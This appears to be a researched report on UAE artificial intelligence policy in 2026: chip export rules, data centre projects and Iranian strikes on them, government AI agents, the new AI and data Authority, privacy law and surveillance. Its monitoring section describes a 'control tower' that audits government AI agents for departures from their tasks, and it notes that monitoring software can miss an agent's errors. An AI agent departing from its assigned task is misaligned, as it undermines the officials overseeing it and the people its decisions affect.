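A Chinese company can use chips it doesn't own by renting computing from a foreign data centre over the internet. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, moved to restrict this with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

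Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre, "wherever located", that supplies a significant volume of computing to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for a significant volume is 12 million units of total processing performance, a US government measure of chip power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small fraction of what G42 may buy. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt.

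The restriction on Chinese customers almost certainly applies to UAE sites. It has no geographical limit, although the UAE isn't among the five countries the bureau singled out for a high risk of diversion (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil). The restriction is in part 744 of the US export regulations, and the July rule expressly kept that part's controls in force for approved buyers. G42 can therefore import chips without a licence for its own use or for an Emirati hospital, but not to rent a large cluster to a Chinese AI company.

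The same applies to chips already in the country. An operator needs a licence to start serving Chinese customers above the threshold, and operators already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. Splitting a customer's work among several sites doesn't keep an operator below the threshold if those sites share their resources as one system.

### What has been announced and what exists

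The published figures mix gigawatts, dollars and chips of different generations, which makes progress look easier to measure than it is.

| Project | Announced | Licensed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE-US AI campus, Abu Dhabi | 5 GW; reportedly up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year | Licence-free for approved buyers since July 2026; no published total | Later phases under revision |
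| Stargate UAE, the campus's first phase | 1 GW, $30 billion | Up to 35,000 GB300 chips or equivalent for G42 as a whole | Under construction; first 200 megawatts (MW) expected in 2026 |
| Microsoft's computing in the UAE | $15.2 billion, 2023 to 2029 | Equivalent of 81,900 older A100 chips | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s in place by November 2025 |
| UAE-France campus near Paris | 1.4 GW | Outside the UAE's licensing rules | First operations planned for 2028 |

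A GB300 chip needs very roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server rack and cooling. The 35,000 chips licensed in 2025 would use about 70 MW, around a third of the power of Stargate UAE's first stage. The reported annual quota of half a million chips would need about 1 GW, so it could supply the whole campus within about five years.

As of 26 October 2026, the campus's first 200 MW was not yet operating but was expected to start by the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. That is 4% of the planned 5 GW. At full size, the campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*), so electricity may limit it even if enough chips are available.

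The same institutions are also investing in France. In February 2025 the UAE agreed to invest €30 billion to €50 billion in AI there, including a 1 GW campus. Three months later MGX, the French state bank Bpifrance, the AI company Mistral and Nvidia presented plans for a larger campus of 1.4 GW at Fouju, south-east of Paris. They planned to begin construction in the second half of 2026.

### The strikes on Gulf data centres

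The UAE had promoted itself to technology companies as a safe place with plenty of energy. In late February 2026 the United States and Israel began airstrikes on Iran, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. In early March drones hit two data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility, citing Amazon's support for the US military.

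The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water from firefighting caused more damage. AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres meant to fail independently, so that customers can keep copies in more than one. In September it said it could not restore data stored only in one of its three UAE zones. Its Bahrain region is effectively offline, with damage in several zones. Most customers had recovered by using backups or copying data they could still reach. The permanent losses therefore fell mainly on those who had kept all their data in one zone, although in Bahrain even a second zone might not have helped.

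Stan reported that Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the company's two UAE sites "were destroyed" on the first day of the war. Both ran through a relationship with Amazon, so he was probably describing the same damage rather than a separate loss.

Benioff was on stage with Al Olama at Dreamforce in September. Al Olama answered that data centres had become "more important than bridges". He said the UAE would change its requirements for them and stop promoting their locations.

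Secrecy has come late for Stargate UAE, the largest site. In April Iran's armed forces had released a video with a map that they said showed the campus, and two people confirmed to Reuters that it is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. A gigawatt campus is also hard to hide from satellites. Withholding addresses may do more to protect smaller data centres in ordinary industrial areas.

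Physical changes would probably help more. Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the government was revising the 5 GW project. The first phase would continue with added protection, while the rest would probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials were considering air defences, underground halls and caves in the northern mountains for the most sensitive data. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned, and Reuters could not establish what the changes would cost or how long they would take. Spreading the project across several sites would make it harder to destroy at once, but each site would need its own power, cooling and guards.

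### Are the chips safe, and who gains?

Supporters of the chip deals argue that large shipments are hard to steal, because a modern AI server rack weighs more than a tonne and an inspector can visit the data centre and count the racks. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made this argument in 2025. The US also keeps an export control officer in the UAE, and American companies will run much of the computing. Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, argued that the July upgrade would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary on it inaccurate (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

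Counting chips helps prevent smuggling but does little about rental, because a rack can stay where it should be while a shell company uses it for a Chinese customer. The November rule was meant to close that gap, but it relies on data centres to find out who really owns their customers. The July rule also removed a safeguard, the official review of each G42 purchase before the chips leave. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, notes that the UAE is the only country in its new export group that belongs to none of the international export control regimes.

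The US keeps some leverage. G42's approval runs out in April 2027, and the bureau has warned countries that tolerate evasion that it may downgrade their export status. G42 also has a strong commercial reason to comply, because its whole building programme depends on American suppliers. It is therefore less likely to breach the rules deliberately than to miss what a customer is doing.

Whether the deals serve American interests is also disputed. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Commerce Department justified the July rule by citing the UAE's status as a major defence partner and its support in the war against Iran. It also valued Emirati investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. American companies gain a large customer, and a UAE that depends on Nvidia and Microsoft has less reason to return to Huawei. But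 the deals also put valuable computing hardware within range of Iranian drones.

Another objection came from Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, who said that "the UAE royal behind G42 and MGX" had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. MGX also used that company's digital currency to pay for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The military reasons for the rule are real, but these financial ties make it hard for the administration to show that it decided on those reasons alone, even though they do not prove that the money influenced the rule. A future Congress or president might reopen the arrangement.

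### How Saudi Arabia and Qatar compare

Saudi Arabia has similar ambitions but a clearer line of command. The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), founded in 2019, runs national data platforms and enforces the country's data protection law, powers the AI Office never had. The computing belongs to Humain, a company backed by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister, launched Humain in May 2025 as its chairman and also chairs the fund and SDAIA. The regulator and the builder therefore both answer to him, whereas in the UAE the federal minister answers to a prime minister from Dubai and the builders answer to Abu Dhabi.

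In September 2026 Saudi Arabia's Humain was going ahead with plans for more than 6 GW and wanted to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to the Saudi newspaper Al Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). That exceeds Abu Dhabi's planned 5 GW, but neither figure is working capacity. The US licensed the same number of chips for Humain and G42 in November 2025. The UAE moved ahead in access to chips in July 2026, because Saudi Arabia is not in the new export group.

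Qatar started later and on a smaller scale. Its sovereign wealth fund owns the AI company Qai, which announced a $20 billion infrastructure venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield in December 2025. The sum covers projects in Qatar and abroad, so domestic capacity can't be estimated from it. Qatar's communications ministry leads on AI policy, while the fund controls the investment. The UAE has a similar division, complicated by its separate emirates.

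### Al Olama's part in the decisions

There is little public evidence that Al Olama shaped the chip deals. The two presidents unveiled the campus, G42 leads it, and Sheikh Tahnoun controls G42. When the US eased its export rules in July 2026, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, welcomed the decision on the country's behalf (Aletihad, *UAE welcomes US decision to ease export controls*, 2026). Reuters sent its questions about the redesign to the companies and to the ministry for advanced technology, which Al Olama does not head.

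He may have advised in private, and Strategy 2031 had listed computing among its foundations years before the campus. The clearest sign of a public role is his announcement at Dreamforce. It concerned the rules for data centres and what the country says about them, and a federal minister can plausibly influence both. Reuters' sources said officials had already been reviewing the infrastructure plans since soon after the first attacks.

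## AI inside the government and the new Authority, 2024 to 2026

Public administration was closer to the AI Office's remit than chips were, because using AI in government services was one of Strategy 2031's objectives. But the Cabinet's own staff and the governments of Dubai and Abu Dhabi still made most of the decisions in this area.

### Chief AI officers, chatbots and the emirates' plans

Dubai's crown prince, Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, opened the Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence in 2023 to help the emirate's departments try out the technology. In April 2024 he launched the Dubai Universal Blueprint for Artificial Intelligence, which offered companies a special AI licence and land for data centres, and required each Dubai government body to appoint a chief AI officer. He approved the first 22 officers in June 2024.

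The Cabinet created a similar post in federal bodies in the same year. A federal officer might look for uses of AI in the health ministry, while a Dubai officer does so in one of the emirate's own departments. Both can change how their organisations work, but there is little public evidence of what they have changed.

The early product most visible to the public was U-Ask, a federal chatbot run by the telecoms regulator. It answers questions in Arabic and English about government services and directs people to the service they need.

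Abu Dhabi had far more money. Its digital strategy for 2025 to 2027 included AED 13 billion (about $3.5 billion) and plans for more than 200 AI tools. Its stated aim is to become the first fully "AI-native" government by 2027, a goal repeated in the Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement's *2025 GITEX wrap day 2* (2025). That term has no agreed meaning, so it will be hard to tell whether Abu Dhabi has succeeded. The emirate also has its own agreement with OpenAI, which it expects to cut some processing times from days to minutes (Essaid, 2026, *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*).

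### Drafting and reviewing laws

In April 2025 the Cabinet approved a system for using AI in lawmaking and a Regulatory Intelligence Office to run it. The new office is part of the Cabinet's General Secretariat, not the AI Office (Dubai Eye 103.8, *UAE Cabinet approves AI powered legislative system*, 2025).

The system starts with a map that links federal and local laws to court rulings, official procedures and public services. It uses large amounts of data to track each law's effects on people and the economy, and regularly suggests amendments. According to The Tribune's *UAE Cabinet approves launch of first integrated regulatory intelligence ecosystem*, it also draws on research centres abroad for examples of good legislation. If court records showed that one unclear clause had caused hundreds of disputes, for instance, the system could flag it and propose new wording, but officials would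 still decide whether to change the law.

The government hopes to shorten the legislative process by up to 70%. Faster drafting alone is unlikely to achieve this, because even an instant draft would save 70% only if drafting took 70% of the time. The rest would have to come from quicker consultation and review, the stages where people catch mistakes. The risk of missing mistakes is greater in the UAE because the Federal National Council can only advise on bills.

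Vincent Straub, an Oxford researcher, warned in the Financial Times in 2025 that AI models still invented things and were not reliable enough for this work. Models have improved greatly since then, but a well-written clause can still be bad policy. The government does not appear to have published figures on time saved or named a law that the system drafted.

### The Cabinet's AI adviser

In June 2025 the prime minister announced that the National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet from January 2026. It would also join the Ministerial Development Council, which prepares Cabinet business, and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. *AI advisors for all UAE government*, published by Middle East AI News, reported that the announcement followed successful trials with the Cabinet. The outlet later described the system as in use on federal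 boards.

On 2 September 2026, the Cabinet approved a "Cabinet AI Adviser System" with 32 specialised assistants. They analyse policies, laws and strategies, estimate their effects, compare foreign practice and follow up on decisions, according to *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026).

The government does not appear to have explained how the two systems are related. Their tasks overlap, but the first also serves company boards, while the September system is for ministers. It could be a new version of the first for the Cabinet's use, or a separate product. Either way, its role is advisory, and the constitution makes ministers personally responsible for their decisions, even when they follow bad advice from software.

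### The plan to move half of government to agents

The government's biggest AI commitment came in April 2026, when the prime minister announced that agentic AI would take over half of government work within two years. The vice president, Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, oversees the plan, and the minister of cabinet affairs, Mohammad Al Gergawi, chairs the taskforce that carries it out, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. Dubai Protocol reported that Al Gergawi briefed the prime minister on progress, with Al Olama present. The AI minister is therefore involved in the plan but does not lead it.

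The OECD's *UAE Plans Massive Government Automation with Agentic AI* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, classed the plan as a "hazard", meaning that harm is plausible, not that any has occurred.

In May the government launched its first four agents, for procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. The customer service agent finds information for employees helping the public, according to The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026). Its errors are usually easy to correct, but the same error rate would matter more in tax audits, which can cost people money.

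More than 100 federal officials attended a workshop in August on how to classify tasks and set priorities, under the motto "human leads, AI enables". The classification may matter more than the motto because it determines which decisions people still make.

The Cabinet approved a full strategy on 25 November. Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) lists these targets:

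- Move 50% of government operations, services and procedures to models supported by agentic AI.
- Train 80,000 federal employees.
- Cut the time needed for government operations and for developing strategies by at least half.
- Improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%.
- Run at least 90% of agentic AI models and systems on secure government infrastructure.

At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved FedAI, the shared platform on which federal bodies will build and run their agents. They will reach it through a single secure gateway and can share what they build, so one ministry could use another's invoice-checking agent without paying for its own. But a fault in a shared agent or in the gateway could affect many ministries at once.

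FedAI's first 17 partners, announced two days later, include Emirati and foreign organisations. A separate group of nine companies, including Microsoft, Google Cloud and Inception42, will help with training, according to *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026). Circuit's *Abu Dhabi's Inception42 installs AI agents across UAE government* reported that Inception42, which is part of G42, also planned to install agents across the federal government. Abu Dhabi's companies thus now supply the federal administration as well as building data centres.

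The public will use the project through Mira, a "concierge" agent due in March 2027. People are supposed to describe what they need in their own language, and Mira will help them get the service. The Cabinet has ordered all federal bodies to connect their services to it.

The individual emirates provide many everyday services, however. Abu Dhabi's Tamm app has more than 1,200 of them and DubaiNow about 380, according to *Mira is a milestone* (Bin Bishr, 2026). Aisha Bin Bishr, who ran Smart Dubai when it published its AI ethics principles, stresses that people must stay in control of their agents. For example, a person who asks Mira to renew a permit should be able to see what Mira is about to submit and stop the request.

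### Half of what?

Federal bodies reported 1,633 digital services in September 2026, half of which is about 816. Reaching that number would not necessarily meet the government's goal, because the goal covers more than services and its wording keeps changing. In April it was half of "sectors, services, and operations", and in August half of "operations, services, and tasks", according to Webindia123's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026). In October Al Olama spoke only of federal services. The November strategy counts operations, services and procedures, but two days later Sheikh Hamdan returned to sectors, services and processes, according to Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap* (2026).

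These versions could produce very different results. A single service, such as a visa renewal, may involve dozens of tasks, and a ministry also has procedures the public never sees, such as hiring. Calculating half of the total requires first deciding what counts as one item.

Even if the government counts only services, it can choose which ones to convert. The 1,633 services handled more than 308 million transactions in a year, an average of about 189,000 each, but some are surely much busier than others. The government could therefore convert 816 rarely used services with little effect on most people, even though converting a few dozen busy ones could affect millions.

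The strategy's call for models "supported by" agentic AI is also loosely worded. An agent that looks up a file for an employee might count the same as one that handles an application from start to finish.

The Cabinet has approved a list of services for the first phase, according to the Dubai Media Office, but there does not appear to be a published baseline for the whole target or a definition of a converted service. Two years from the April announcement would be April 2028, but in October Al Olama spoke of the next two years, which would move the deadline to October 2028.

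The quality target is the hardest to interpret. It makes sense only if it means 90% fewer errors, which would raise the share of correct decisions in a department from, say, 80% to 98%. A 90% increase in the share itself would take it to 152%. To show that it had met the target, the government would need to know how many errors its employees make today. The training target, like those of the AI Office's earlier courses, is a number of people to train and doesn't measure results.

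### One authority for promotion and oversight

In June 2026, the prime minister approved the Authority, which takes over the functions of the AI Office, the telecoms regulator's digital government arm, and the UAE Data Office. The government created the Data Office by decree-law in 2021, but it never became fully operational, according to *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026) by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

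The Authority's mandate is much wider than the AI Office's was. It will propose laws, lead the national AI strategy, manage government data and how federal bodies share it, and run national data platforms. It will also set standards and ensure that federal bodies comply with them, according to the Dubai Media Office. If the Authority receives the powers this list implies, it could require ministries to act, which the AI Office could only persuade them to do.

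That depends on its founding law, which does not appear to have been published by early December 2026. The UAE has been more open about other agencies. UAE Legislation's *Federal Decree by Law Establishing and Regulating the National Media Authority* (2025) shows that the decree-law was issued in September 2025, three months before it took effect. *UAE establishes new federal authority for AI and data*, by another law firm, Al Tamimi, notes that the Authority's importance will depend on whether it can make rules, supervise and enforce. The announcement mentions compliance only for federal bodies, so the Authority's power over private companies is especially unclear.

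There is a good case for a single body, because AI systems need data and a ministry that wanted to use another's records previously had to deal with several agencies with overlapping duties. One authority can set a common format, settle disputes and take responsibility for the result. The need is evident in a parliamentary report from August 2026, which found no clear national framework for using AI tools in official statistics, according to the newspaper Emarat Al Youm.

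The argument against the Authority is that it will have to check its own work, because it must both speed up the adoption of AI and govern it. *UAE Unifies AI, Data and Cybersecurity Under New Cabinet-Level Authority*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, points out this dual mandate. If one of the Authority's data platforms exposed personal records two months before a deadline, the officials who should suspend the platform would report to the same chairman as those who had promised to deliver it. Morgan Lewis also raised the possibility that AI and digital government would crowd out data protection in the early phase.

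The second argument seems stronger for personal data than for technical standards. Few people would suffer if the Authority both wrote and checked rules on file formats, but someone with no stake in the project needs to handle privacy complaints. The UAE's financial free zones in Dubai and Abu Dhabi already each have a data protection commissioner who issues decisions and penalties. The government could give the Authority's data protection staff similar independence without splitting the Authority again.

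### The data protection law

The Personal Data Protection Law of 2021 took effect in January 2022. It requires organisations to get a person's consent before using their data, with some exceptions. People can ask to see, correct or delete the data an organisation holds about them, and can object to significant decisions made purely by automated means.

Much of this is not yet working. The Cabinet was supposed to issue implementing rules within six months, but both law firms found in June 2026 that it had not. Companies get six months to comply once the rules appear, so that period has not begun. The law names the Data Office as the regulator, but that office never properly opened. A bank employee in Dubai's financial free zone can therefore complain to an active regulator, while a shop employee outside the zone has no equivalent.

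The largest gap would remain even after the rules were finished, because the country's main privacy law, the data protection law, exempts government data, government bodies that handle personal data, and data held by security and judicial authorities. These exemptions would cover the half of its work that the government plans to automate. The law also excludes health and banking data that have their own legislation. An applicant could not rely on the data protection law at all if a government AI agent rejected a permit, whereas a private bank's customer might have a right to object to an agent's rejection of a loan under that law or banking legislation.

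### Monitoring the agents

In October 2026 Al Olama described a safeguard that partly answers this concern. He told a conference in Dubai that the federal government has a "control tower" for its AI agents. It records what the agents do and how they reach decisions, and employees and other AI systems continuously audit the records, according to Emarat Al Youm. The purpose is to detect when an agent departs from its task. Al Olama also said that AI must earn trust before it receives wider powers (Ibrahim, 2026, *Omar Al Olama*).

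The design is sensible because people cannot read every record when agents handle millions of transactions, so software has to select the cases that deserve attention. A central log also lets auditors spot an agent making the same mistake in several ministries. But the software can miss errors too, especially if its model is similar to that of the agent it is checking.

Al Olama's description leaves open practical questions such as how quickly staff can stop an agent and who repairs the damage. It also concerns the government's view of its agents, not the public's. An applicant would benefit more from a right to see the record of their case and have an official reconsider the case.

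### Surveillance and human rights

Critics of the UAE's use of technology have focused mainly on its security agencies. In 2016 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examined text messages sent to the Emirati human rights activist Ahmed Mansoor. The links in them would have installed Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, on his phone. In 2018 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison over his social media posts.

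Reuters reported in 2019 that former American intelligence staff had helped the UAE hack the phones of activists, journalists and foreign officials. Three of them later agreed to pay about $1.7 million to resolve criminal charges in the United States. Also in 2019, the New York Times reported that the Emirati government used ToTok, a popular messaging app with links to G42, to spy on its users. Apple and Google removed the app from their stores.

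In 2021, the High Court in London found it more likely than not that agents of Prime Minister Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the state of Dubai or the UAE had used Pegasus on the phones of his former wife, Princess Haya, and people close to her. The court found that they did so with his express or implied authority.

Critics also object to surveillance of public spaces. Dubai's police have used Oyoon, a network of cameras with facial recognition, since 2018. Before the 2023 climate summit in Dubai, Human Rights Watch said the UAE used advanced technology to monitor public places, online activity and personal devices.

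The government and the companies reject much of this. Sheikh Mohammed denied the allegations in the London case. The foreign ministry said reports in 2021 that the UAE had used Pegasus against journalists were "categorically false". After the Reuters report, the minister Anwar Gargash said the country had to protect itself in a difficult region, but denied that it had targeted Americans or friendly countries. ToTok's developers denied spying, and the telecoms regulator said Emirati law prohibits unlawful interception. Dubai's police said their cameras had helped them arrest 319 suspects in 2018.

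These denials are not equally credible. The London finding came from a judge who had heard expert evidence, and Citizen Lab published its technical analysis for others to check. The report on ToTok relied partly on unnamed American officials, so outsiders can check less of it.

These findings concern intelligence agencies, police forces, private contractors and, in the London case, the ruler of Dubai. None identified the AI Office as taking part. The Office has a narrower responsibility, for writing principles on privacy and human oversight that did not bind any of these bodies.

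The Authority will be in a different position because it will manage data sharing between federal bodies. Linking records can spare people from submitting the same document repeatedly, but it can also make it easier to track a person across health, travel and employment records. There is no public evidence that the Authority's platforms are used for such tracking. However, the privacy law does not cover government and security data, so people have to trust the agencies not to use records linked for convenience to track them.
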